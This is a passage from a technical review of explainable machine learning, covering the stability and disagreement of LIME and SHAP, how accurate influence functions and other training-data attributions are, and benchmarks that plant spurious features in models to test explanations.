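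A very small neighbourhood can also make explanations stable but uninformative. One version of GLIME hides each patch with probability $1/(1+e^{1/\sigma^2})$, which reproduces LIME's weights. At the default width of 0.25, this probability is about one in nine million. If the software follows this formula, 400 samples of an image with 20 patches will almost always be 400 copies of the original. The explanations would then agree perfectly because none of them contained any information about the patches. Another version adds random noise to the image, so its samples differ from the original.

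### Slightly different inputs

To test explanations on nearby inputs, researchers often use the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the input:

$$\hat L(x) = \max_{x' \text{ near } x} \frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert}$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the list of scores for input $x$. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, compared LIME and SHAP on two classifiers of points in a plane. For a linear classifier, both methods gave similar explanations to neighbouring points. For a small neural network, the explanations varied greatly within small areas. In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018), the same researchers found that a little random noise in the input could change the explanations drastically, even when the model itself was robust.

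Part of this variation may come from rerunning the method, since LIME draws new samples for every input unless the researcher fixes the draws. Some of the variation may also be correct. With all 80 past applicants as background, SHAP's score for the job would fall from 0.2125 to 0.1375 if the approved loan applicant had no savings. The job should get less credit, because it adds less to the score of someone without savings.

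In *Assessing Explanation Fragility of SHAP using Counterfactuals*, Käsbohrer, Mair and Jiang (2026) used realistic changes to the inputs instead of random noise. For each person in four tabular datasets, they generated plausible counterfactuals with several random seeds, removed duplicates and kept the nearest ones. They used the same background sample for every comparison, so resampling could not cause differences between explanations. They tested a logistic regression, a neural network and several kinds of decision tree. They also compared stability between groups of people, which a lender could do to check whether one group gets less stable explanations than another.

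The researchers report that small, realistic changes to an input can shift the scores a lot. But some SHAP scores have to change for a counterfactual, because its predicted outcome is different and the scores must add up to the model's output. For the logistic regression, on the scale the researchers used, a feature's score changes by exactly its coefficient times the change in its value, so even a large shift describes the model accurately.

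Low sensitivity to the input does not show that an explanation is accurate. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared LIME, SHAP and a third method on logistic regression and naive Bayes, which are simple enough that the correct scores can be calculated from the models themselves. LIME was the least robust of the three but the most accurate.

### Rerunning SHAP

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on SHAP. In its example, a model gave a loan applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk. One run of SHAP gave the credit amount, existing loans and loan duration as the top three features. Another run, for the same applicant, model and prediction, gave savings, the current account and credit history. Over five runs, existing loans ranked anywhere from second to eleventh.

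This applicant is an extreme case. For the typical applicant in the same dataset, three features stayed in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

The researchers used four tabular datasets and five types of model, from decision trees to neural networks. They computed SHAP scores for each prediction with 100 background examples, once for each of five random seeds (the numbers that start a computer's random draws), which gives ten pairs of runs to compare. They used separate seeds for training the model and for choosing the background examples, so they could vary one and hold the other fixed.

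On the two small datasets, with 392 and 988 records, retraining the model generally changed the explanations more than redrawing the background. On the two large ones, with about 45,000 records each, redrawing the background changed them more. A lender with few records therefore can't remove most of the variation by improving SHAP. Its retrained models may rely on different features, and each explanation may be accurate for its own model.

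The table shows how often two runs differed when the model stayed fixed. The figures are for FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data, whose top three features differed between runs most often.

| Dataset | Prediction | Features | Pairs of runs with a different top three | Pairs with a different top feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | bad credit risk | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | onset of diabetes | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
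| ACS Income | income above $50,000 | 8 | 24% | – |
| Give Me Some Credit | serious late payment | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |

On the first two datasets, most changes were to the features in second or third place. On Give Me Some Credit, even the top feature changed at least once in five runs for 68% of people. If a lender took its reasons for refusal from a single run, the main reason given to some applicants would depend on the random seed.

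### Small distances, different reasons

The same explanations looked stable when Hwang and colleagues used another common measure, the straight-line distance between the lists of scores. Almost no pair of runs exceeded their threshold on any dataset.

Suppose six features score 0.050, 0.049, 0.048, 0.046, 0.045 and 0.044. In the next run, the first three fall by 0.004 and the others rise by 0.004. The top three features are now all different, but the distance between the two lists of scores is only about 0.01. The researchers based their threshold on the distance between two partly random divisions of a fixed total, and for ten features their formula gives about 0.125. Distance is a reasonable measure for someone who reads the scores, but the ranking matters more for an applicant who sees only a list of reasons.

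A confident prediction doesn't guarantee a stable explanation. Hwang and colleagues compared predictions above 90% or below 10% with those between 40% and 60%, and found that explanations were generally less stable for the uncertain predictions. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, however, explanations of confident predictions were at least as unstable for several types of model. The researchers suggest that the features' scores there are small and close together, so slight changes reorder them.

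### What better estimators fix

Sampling error in SHAP comes mainly from the choice of background examples and the choice of feature groups to query. An estimator that reduces the error from one choice may not reduce the error from the other.

Leverage-score sampling, which Christopher Musco and R. Teal Witter proposed for SHAP in 2025, improves the choice of which groups to query. It uses leverage scores, which measure how strongly one data point can influence a regression. This helps when there are too many groups to try them all. Ten features give only 1,024 groups, and Hwang and colleagues' budget covered every one. A better choice of groups could therefore have done little about the variation they found on their three datasets with ten features or fewer.

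Compress Then Explain (CTE) instead improves the background by selecting examples that together resemble the full data. On Give Me Some Credit, it reduced the share of pairs with a different top feature from 42.9% to 32%, but on German Credit and Diabetes the share rose slightly.

K-means, which groups similar records and uses one representative of each group, made the runs much more consistent. But the results often differed from those with the full training data, because the representatives form a different background. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed in 89% of comparisons with k-means, against 6% with ordinary random samples.

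A larger background helps more reliably, though not at every step. On Give Me Some Credit, increasing it from 100 to 1,600 examples reduced the share of pairs of runs with different top three features from 49% to 19%. On Diabetes, using all 313 training records removed almost all the differences. On German Credit, 9% to 13% of pairs still differed for the neural networks with the full background, because 16 features form 65,536 groups and SHAP queried at most 1,024 of them. On a heart-rhythm dataset with 278 features, about four in five pairs had a different top three.

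Full accuracy takes many queries on a large dataset, about 37 million for one person if all 36,000 training records of Give Me Some Credit are used as background. Hwang and colleagues recommend running SHAP several times and reporting how much each score and rank varies. With 100 background examples, one run took about ten seconds per person in their setup, so five runs would take under a minute. The lender can also average the runs. When SHAP covers every group of features, averaging the scores from five backgrounds of 100 gives the same result as using all 500 examples as one background.

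None of these estimators helps someone decide which background to use. They also can't remove variation from retraining, since they only estimate the scores of one particular model.

### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, began by interviewing 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs. All but one thought the scores were not comparable across methods.

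The researchers turned these concerns into six measures. In the table's example, one method gives the job 0.4, the savings 0.3 and the credit history −0.2. The other gives the job −0.4, the credit history −0.3 and the savings 0.2. Both methods rank features by absolute value.

| Measure | What it calculates | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | share of top features that both methods list | 1 |
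| Rank agreement | share that both list in the same position | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | share that both list with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | share with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | similarity of the two orders, from −1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | share of feature pairs that both put in the same order | 2/3 |

They then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods. They either increased the number of samples until the explanations barely changed or used far more samples than usual, so sampling noise can't account for much of the disagreement between methods. On COMPAS, which has seven features, they computed SHAP exactly. Even so, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, which has more features, and at least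 as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression.

For news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. For photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely on which patches mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, two of the gradient methods, scored individual pixels and had a rank correlation of 0.001.

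*Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) applied similar measures to models that summarise news. It compared four explanation methods on 500 articles and also found considerable disagreement, with LIME agreeing least with the others. Dividing the articles into coherent segments increased some kinds of agreement.

Krishna and colleagues also asked 25 people, about half of them from industry, to compare pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions. In 68% of cases, participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. This doesn't show how common disagreement is, because the researchers chose pairs with different levels of agreement. When participants saw a disagreement involving Kernel SHAP, they chose it two thirds of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition.

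Fourteen participants said they met such disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving them, and two suggested a measure such as fidelity. Krishna and colleagues' figure of 86% without a principled approach combines the first two groups, twelve people in all. This is reason to worry about practice, but the sample is too small to estimate how most data scientists behave.

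### Error or a different question?

In Krishna and colleagues' experiments, the plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. The definitions of these gradient methods can produce this pattern even for a very simple model.

Suppose a score adds 0.01 for each year of age and 0.02 for each year in a job, and the applicant is 60 and has been in the job for five years. The gradient ranks the job first, because an extra year in the job adds more than an extra year of age. Gradient times input ranks age first, because age contributes 0.6 and the job 0.1. Both rankings are correct, but the gradient is useful for finding out how to raise the score, and gradient times input for finding out what makes up the current score.

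Sarpong and Commey conclude that disagreement between methods is informative only when they share a value function, reference input and way of altering inputs. They advise first checking that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, then comparing the value functions. If everything matches, as with two exact calculations of SHAP on the same background, any difference must be an error.

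Developers can also train a model so that explanation methods disagree less about it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between the methods to the training objective and lets developers choose how much disagreement to allow. This changes the model, so the new agreement can't show which explanation of the old model was right.

Even without such training, agreement between two methods is weak evidence that an explanation is correct if the methods work in similar ways. LIME and Kernel SHAP hide the same patches of a photograph and fit a weighted sum to the model's outputs. If the model behaves oddly on images with missing patches, both methods can make the same mistake.

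## Retraining tests: how accurate training-data explanations are

The lender can check a training-data explanation directly by deleting a record, retraining the model and comparing the change in the score with the estimated change. In the loan example, the influence function's estimates were slightly too small.

Removing one record from a training set of 80 leaves an ordinary training set of 79, so retraining can test a training-data explanation directly. Feature attributions have no equally direct test, because removing a feature from an application means putting something in its place, and the result depends on the replacement.

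### Two measures of accuracy

To calculate a leave-one-out correlation, researchers pick a test case and some training examples, retrain the model without each example in turn, and compare the estimated effect of each removal on the test case with the actual effect. The Pearson correlation measures how close the pairs of numbers come to a straight line, while the Spearman correlation compares only their order. Both measure whether the relative effects are right, so they can miss errors in size. In the loan model, both correlations are 1 even though every nonzero influence estimate is 10% too small.

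In a large training set, the effect of one example is often too small to measure. The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Sung Min Park and colleagues introduced with TRAK, therefore removes many examples at once. Researchers draw random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_M$ of a fixed size, retrain on each, and compare the new outputs with the summed scores of the examples in the subset:

$$\text{LDS} = \rho\left(\Bigl[\sum_{i \in S_j} \tau_i\Bigr]_{j=1}^{M},\; \bigl[f(S_j)\bigr]_{j=1}^{M}\right)$$

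Here $\tau_i$ is the score of example $i$, $f(S_j)$ is the output after retraining on $S_j$, and $\rho$ is the Spearman correlation. Researchers usually average the result over many test cases.

Suppose the lender retrains on five random subsets of 40 past applicants. Only past applicants who gave the same three answers as the new applicant affect the score. The influence function assigns 0.02 to each of these applicants who repaid and −0.08 to each who defaulted.

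| Subset | Repayers kept | Defaulters kept | Sum of influence scores | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| B | 7 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.875 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| D | 5 | 2 | −0.06 | 0.71 |
| E | 3 | 2 | −0.10 | 0.60 |

The sums rank B above A, but retraining gives A the higher score. The other three are in the right order, so the LDS is 0.9. The error arises because the influence function treats each record's effect as fixed, whereas the real score jumps to 1 once no defaulters are left.

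A sum of individual scores can't express such joint effects. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that two quite different patterns of joint effects can produce the same individual scores, and the LDS then can't be used to distinguish them. When the effects of examples add up, the LDS is also informative about single examples. Chen and colleagues, who developed MAGE and SPELL, show that the Pearson correlation over random groups then equals the correlation between the estimated and true effects of individual examples.

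### From logistic regression to deep networks

Influence functions work well on convex models, whose loss has a single lowest point. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) found in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that the estimates closely matched the results of retraining for logistic regressions on cancer and diabetes data. Koh and Liang had also reported good agreement for an image network, but it had only 2,600 parameters.

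Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested how far this success extends. They began with iris-flower classification networks small enough that the Hessian could be computed exactly. The Spearman correlation between the influence estimates and the retraining results was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers also lowered it, and the estimated parameter changes were especially poor beyond five layers. The loss curved more sharply in deeper networks, which makes a straight-line approximation less accurate.

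They then tested larger networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). The table gives Spearman correlations for networks trained with weight decay and lists the deeper networks towards the bottom.

| Network | MNIST, image with the highest loss | MNIST, image with median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
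| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The estimates are generally less accurate for deeper networks, but weight decay doesn't always help. ResNet18 reached 0.69 without weight decay on the CIFAR-10 image with the highest loss. Each figure comes from one test image and the 40 training images with the highest influence scores, so small differences between cells mean little. Using only top-scoring images also makes the test easier. For the small network, the estimates were much less accurate for training images with lower scores.

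On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, the correlations for two test images were below 0.15. These low correlations may be due to a flaw in the test. Basu and colleagues obtained their "true" effects by training the finished model a little further without one image. When they trained it further on all the images, the loss on one of the two test images fell by 0.68. A change that large can hide the effect of removing a single photograph.

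### What influence functions estimate instead

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) wrote that it remained unclear why influence functions are fragile. Bae and colleagues had already proposed that influence functions estimate something other than the result of retraining, and had divided the difference between the two into five parts.

| Source of disagreement | Retraining from scratch | Influence function |
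|---|---|---|
| Starting point | starts from random parameters | starts from the finished model |
| Damping | lets the parameters move freely | penalises moving far from the finished model |
| Unfinished training | fits the labels further if it runs longer | treats the finished model as already optimal |
| Straight-line approximation | follows the true curve | extends the slope at the finished model |
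| Solving for the inverse Hessian | doesn't need it | usually approximates it |

Only the last two rows describe errors in the calculation. In models ranging from small networks to a language model, Bae and colleagues found that the other three caused most of the disagreement. They combined those three differences into a new target, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF):

$$\arg\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D\bigl(f(\theta, x_i),\, f(\theta^s, x_i)\bigr) \;-\; \frac{1}{N} L(z, \theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta^s \rVert^2$$

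Here $\theta^s$ denotes the parameters of the finished model and $z$ is the example to remove. The first term keeps the new model's outputs on the training data close to the finished model's, as measured by a difference $D$ derived from the loss. The second term pushes the model to fit $z$ less well, and the third keeps the parameters from moving far from $\theta^s$.

Suppose the lender had stopped training early, when the score for the applicant's group was 0.7 on its way to 0.8. If the lender then deleted a defaulter and trained until the score settled, it would reach 0.889. Of that 0.189 rise, 0.1 would have happened without the deletion. The PBRF without damping gives 0.778, so its estimate of the deletion's effect is only 0.078. If training had finished at 0.8, the PBRF and retraining would both give 0.889.

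Bae and colleagues removed 20 random training examples, one at a time, from MNIST networks and compared the influence estimates with three versions of the ground truth. The table gives the Spearman correlations.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
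| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

This test was harder than that of Basu and colleagues because it used only twenty examples, and most random examples have tiny effects. Chance could explain many of the differences in the first two columns, but it is unlikely to explain the consistently higher figures in the last column.

Whether the PBRF is useful depends on the user's purpose. Bae and colleagues argue that a developer looking for mislabelled examples doesn't need exact retraining effects, and show that the PBRF can find such examples. An applicant who disputes a record wants to know what the lender would have decided if it had never held that record. The PBRF doesn't measure this, because it keeps the model close to what it learned with the record included. A lender choosing data for its next model also needs to know the effect of retraining.

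*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts the PBRF interpretation for language models, which developers rarely train until the loss stops falling. Wei and colleagues compared the estimates with the results of their own test, which trains the finished model further. Simple products of gradients matched the results well at first but less well as training continued. Influence functions were more consistent, but never matched the results as well as the gradient products did at their best. So influence functions are not clearly the best choice even for questions about the finished model.

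### When retraining gives no stable answer

All these tests assume that removing an example has one true effect. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, checked this by treating the effect as a random quantity. For each training image, they compared 50 models trained with it and 50 trained without it, taken from the last five checkpoints of ten runs. They used small data sets so they could test every pairing of a training image with a test image (135,000 pairs for digits and 250,000 for CIFAR-10).

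The p-value for each pair is the probability that chance alone would produce an average effect at least as large. By convention, values below 0.05 count as evidence of a real effect. With a two-layer network on digits, the average p-value was 0.025 when only the order of the training images varied and 0.331 when the starting parameters varied. On CIFAR-10, the averages were 0.487 and 0.692. Larger models were less stable. When only the order varied, a three-layer network averaged 0.370 on digits and a vision transformer averaged 0.786.

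If no image had any effect, a well-calibrated test would give an average p-value of 0.5. The reported averages are higher, which suggests that the p-values are better for comparing settings than as exact probabilities. The noise measure also includes differences between models with different starting parameters, so it can hide an effect that would be consistent if each model were compared only with its own counterpart.

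Still, for many pairs, the random variation was larger than the effect of removing the image, so the same training image could look helpful in one run and harmful in the next. A few pairs had stable effects in most experiments, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attributions only for these. Finding them requires training many models, which influence functions are supposed to avoid.

None of the estimation methods tested produced average scores that correlated with the average effect of retraining. One method, the cosine between gradients, was much more stable than retraining, with an average p-value of 0.003 on digits, compared with 0.331 for retraining. Nguyen and colleagues call this overconfident. Someone who ran only the cosine method would see consistent scores and have no reason to suspect that the effects of retraining are unstable.

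Unlike this noise, most of the noise in SHAP shrinks with more samples, because two runs on the same model and background population estimate the same correct value. More retraining gives a more precise average effect, but the effect still varies just as much from one model to another. MAGIC avoids this problem by explaining only one particular training run.

The noise also lowers the LDS. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give a formula for the version that uses the Pearson correlation:

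$$\rho_{\text{measured}} = \frac{\rho_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}}$$

$R$ is the number of retrainings per subset, and $\lambda$ is the variance from random choices in training divided by the variance from the choice of data. For a typical test image in the CIFAR-10 experiment, $\lambda$ was 3.43, so even a perfect method would score only 0.48 with one retraining per subset and 0.77 with five. In the two text experiments, $\lambda$ was 0.19 and 0.39, so a perfect method would score at least 0.85 with one retraining per subset.

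Two studies can therefore report different scores for the same method just because they retrained a different number of times. Vary and colleagues propose estimating the noise from as few as two retrainings per subset and correcting for it. They could reproduce the usual five-retraining score with between a fifth and half as many retrainings.

### Similarity against influence

Pezeshkpour and colleagues used a simpler test that doesn't require a method to predict the size of any effect. For each of 50 test sentences, they removed the training examples that a method ranked highest, retrained the text classifier, and measured how far the probability of the classifier's original answer fell. They used the film reviews and sentence pairs described earlier. The table gives the average fall in percentage points.

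| Method | Reviews, 50 removed | Reviews, 500 removed | Sentence pairs, 50 removed | Sentence pairs, 500 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Similarity, straight-line distance | 3 | 54 | 10 | 27 |
| Similarity, cosine | 7 | 43 | 9 | 31 |
| Influence function, last layer | 5 | 53 | 4 | 41 |
| Representer points | 11 | 49 | 0 | 23 |
| Dot product of gradients | 6 | 52 | 2 | 45 |

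No method did best in every test. Similarity did about as well as influence functions on reviews. On sentence pairs, it did better when 50 examples were removed but worse when 500 were. Similarity may be enough if the aim is to find a large set of examples that together support a prediction. But the test can't show which of the 500 examples mattered, which a loan applicant would need to know to dispute a single record.

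Similarity also saves less time here, because this test used influence functions on only the last layer, which took less than a hundredth of a second per sentence. The six days mentioned earlier was for influence functions on five layers.

### The best scores and their cost

The highest scores come from methods that trace the whole training run. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) compared four methods in their paper on *Bergson*, a software library for training-data explanations. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on Wikipedia text, then tested the methods using 50 test passages and 400 retrained models.

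| Method | How it works | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | works back through every training step | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | does so approximately, in a few segments | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | applies an influence function to the finished model | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | also compresses the gradients, to handle very large data sets | 0.184 |

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom had found a similar gap. MAGIC scored close to 1 on both CIFAR-10 and Gemma-2B, while existing methods reached only about 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and did no better than guessing on Gemma-2B. The test favors MAGIC because the retrained models repeat the original run's random choices. TRAK aims to predict the average over many runs, so its score on a single run understates how well it predicts that average.

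MAGIC loses more accuracy on some models than on others as more data is removed. In Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, its LDS fell from 0.91 with 1% of the images removed to 0.78 with 5% removed. For their small language model, it stayed above 0.99 in both cases.

The accuracy of attribution scores also depends on the training settings. Lee and colleagues varied a small constant in the optimiser, the rule that updates the parameters, for a language model with 86 million parameters. The scores were unusable when the constant was zero, but the LDS was 0.96 when it was one millionth. At one ten-thousandth or more, the model no longer learned arithmetic. A developer may therefore have to plan for attribution before training begins.

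MAGIC takes about 15 minutes on a single A100 graphics processor to explain the prediction for one CIFAR-10 image. Ilyas and Engstrom estimate that TRAK and EK-FAC take 20 to 100 times as long for one image, but hardly any longer for many images than for one. MAGIC is therefore faster for a single disputed decision, but TRAK and EK-FAC become faster somewhere between 20 and 100 predictions. For 500 predictions, MAGIC would take about five days.

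Retraining the largest models hundreds of times is impractical, but a single removal test may be feasible. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter language model on text related to biosecurity, and used MAGIC to score each token (a word or part of a word) by how much it helped on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the top 10% of tokens raised the model's loss on the test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. This shows that the top-ranked tokens mattered as a group, but not that MAGIC ordered them correctly.

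Quirke and colleagues advise using the method closest to MAGIC that the budget allows. But MAGIC and SOURCE need intermediate states of the model from training, and the developers of many downloadable models release only the final one. Outsiders can then use these two methods only on fine-tuning they do themselves. To explain what the model learned before that, they have to use methods like EK-FAC and TrackStar, which had the lowest scores in the comparison.

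## Tests on models with planted flaws

Instead of a retraining test, researchers usually test feature attributions by building a model that relies on features they know in advance and checking whether the explanations identify them. Suppose a lender stamps the file of every past applicant who repaid, then trains a model on scans of the files. The model can predict repayment perfectly from the stamp alone, so a good explanation should point to the stamp.

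As with the patient IDs in the medical data, the model's accuracy would not reveal the stamp, because held-back test cases often contain the same spurious signals as the training data (*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, 2026).

### LIME on deliberately simple classifiers

Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees that could use at most ten words in any one review to tell positive reviews of books and DVDs from negative ones. LIME listed over 90% of the words the classifiers used, for both types of classifier and both sets of reviews. A simpler method that removes one word at a time did much worse on the decision trees, because removing a single word often leaves a tree's output unchanged.

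The test was easy for LIME. A logistic regression is close to the weighted sum that LIME fits, and neither classifier used more words than an explanation could list. A large neural network may combine thousands of features. The 90% figure also measures only whether LIME listed the right words, not whether their coefficients had the right size or sign.

In a second test, Ribeiro and colleagues planted a flaw by adding ten meaningless features to the data. Each feature was twice as common in one class as in the other in the training and validation data, but equally common in both classes in the final test data. They then looked for pairs of random forests that did equally well on the validation data but differed by at least five percentage points on the final test. A simulated user chose between the forests in each pair by counting the predictions that depended on meaningless features LIME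 had listed. The user picked the better forest more often with LIME than with the word-removal method. But the simulated user recognised every meaningless feature, which a real developer often can't do.

### Models built by hand

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, set the weights of small neural networks by hand to give each network one simple behaviour. In one network, a feature can cancel another. For example, if a patient has taken a fever-reducing drug, a normal temperature is uninformative. The table gives the average squared error of each method's scores, where 0 is perfect.

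| Method | Weighted sum | One feature cancels another | One feature changes another's weight | Output requires all conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.064 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.355 |
| Shapley values from sampled orders | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.010 |

Lee and colleagues blame the errors of LIME and Kernel SHAP on fitting a weighted sum to a non-linear model. That can't be the whole explanation for Kernel SHAP, whose regression gives exact Shapley values for any model if it covers every group of features. The last two rows give estimates of the same quantity, so the difference between them probably comes from too few queries.

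The errors also depend on how the right answer is defined. Lee and colleagues defined it as the change in the output when features are set to a reference value, usually zero. In the loan model, removing the savings lowers the output for the approved applicant by 0.4, while the Shapley value of the savings is 0.25. A benchmark that took 0.4 as the right answer would count SHAP's 0.25 as an error, even though it is correct by SHAP's own definition.

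The benchmark is most useful where the right answer is certain. It exposed a fault in a popular software library, whose version of DeepLIFT had an error of 62.9 on a network where the correct version had none. Lee and colleagues also trained a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained a trigger word. Deleting one word at a time assigned all the attribution to the trigger, but LIME assigned it only 37% and Kernel SHAP 13.5%. On a second version of the model, which responded to the trigger less reliably, no method assigned the trigger more than 8%.

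### Correlated features

Most benchmarks train a model on artificial data instead of building it by hand. Researchers then know what the labels depend on, but not necessarily what the model uses. The difference matters most when features are correlated.

*Local MDI+* (2025) used 250 cases with 100 features, half of which were correlated with one another. Six of the correlated features determined the outcome. When the correlation was strong, LIME and TreeSHAP ranked those six below features from the other half, which had no connection with the outcome.

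The explanations may have described the model correctly, even though this result looks like a clear failure. Any of the 50 correlated features can stand in for the six, so the model may have relied a little on many of them. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) concedes a similar point about its own benchmark, which divides credit equally within each group of correlated features. If a model uses only one of two correlated features, an explanation that credits only that one is also legitimate.

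Scoring whole groups of features avoids some of this ambiguity. In *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio* (2026), SHAP ranked three blocks of correlated features correctly once the researchers averaged the scores within each block.

A method can also pass a test by luck. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) trained decision trees on two kinds of data. In the first, the label depended on whether exactly one of two features was present, so both mattered equally. In the second, only the first feature mattered. LIME gave the two features similar importance in both cases, so it would have passed a benchmark with only the first kind of data. SHAP tended to favour one feature, and no method matched the true importance on average across all the datasets.

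### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

*Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested feature attributions and training-data explanations on the same flawed image models. The models estimated children's stage of development from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays, or identified dog breeds. To create the flaws, the researchers added a small hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class, such as the children who had not reached puberty.

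To confirm that a model had learned the signal, they calculated a spurious score. They took images without the signal that the model assigned to some other class, added the signal, and counted how many moved to the class $c$ that had carried it in training:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\bigl(f(x \text{ with signal}) = c \;\big|\; f(x) \ne c\bigr)$$

A model counted as flawed if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and every class.

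A feature attribution for an image is a map of the pixels that mattered. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps using an index of visual similarity, on which they treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. They had three measures:

- Known signal: does the flawed model's map for an image with the signal resemble a map that highlights only the signal? It should.
- Unknown signal: for an image without the signal, does the flawed model's map resemble the normal model's? If it does, nothing in the map would alert a developer.
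- False alarm: for an image with the signal, does the normal model's map resemble the flawed model's, or the map that highlights only the signal? It should not, because the normal model ignores the signal.

The table shows the results for Integrated Gradients. The stripes gave similar results to the tag.

| Measure | Tag: hands | Tag: knees | Tag: dogs | Blur: hands | Blur: knees | Blur: dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
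| Known signal (higher is better) | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Unknown signal (lower is better) | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| False alarm, against the flawed model's map (lower is better) | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| False alarm, against the signal-only map (lower is better) | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 | – | – | – |

The maps usually highlighted a tag when the image contained one, but they largely missed the blur. The signal-only map may be too strict a standard, because a model that relies on the tag can still partly use the bones.

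Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown signal. A simple reason to accept this is that an accurate map of an image without a tag cannot highlight the tag. The flawed and normal models' maps in the second row were only weakly similar, which seems to count against the conclusion, but a developer usually has no normal version of the model for comparison, and two normal models might also produce different maps.

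The false alarms are more troubling. For the dogs, the normal model's maps scored 0.77 for similarity to the tag-only map, while the flawed model's scored 0.79. With plain gradients, the normal model's maps scored higher than the flawed model's, at 0.76 against 0.71. A developer who saw the tag highlighted could therefore tell very little about whether the model relied on it.

Another method, guided backpropagation, had the best scores for a known tag, between 0.76 and 0.88. But its maps for flawed and normal models were also the most similar, with scores of 0.64 to 0.75 on images without the tag. Its maps seem to depend heavily on the image and only partly on the model.

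All four attribution methods in this experiment use gradients, so the results apply to LIME and SHAP only by analogy. The argument about images without a tag holds for any feature attribution, but the false-alarm figures might differ.

For the training-data explanations, Adebayo and colleagues calculated influence functions on a linear model trained to imitate the network. The linear model's outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the network's. For each test image, the researchers measured what share of the top-ranked training images came from the same class.

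For test images with the signal, this share was higher in the flawed models for all three signals, including the blur. The training images in the affected class all carried the signal, so a developer looking for it would have seen it throughout the list, but one who wasn't might have been reassured that so many of the examples came from the right class. For test images without the signal, the researchers found no significant difference between flawed and normal models.

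### LIME and SHAP on altered photographs

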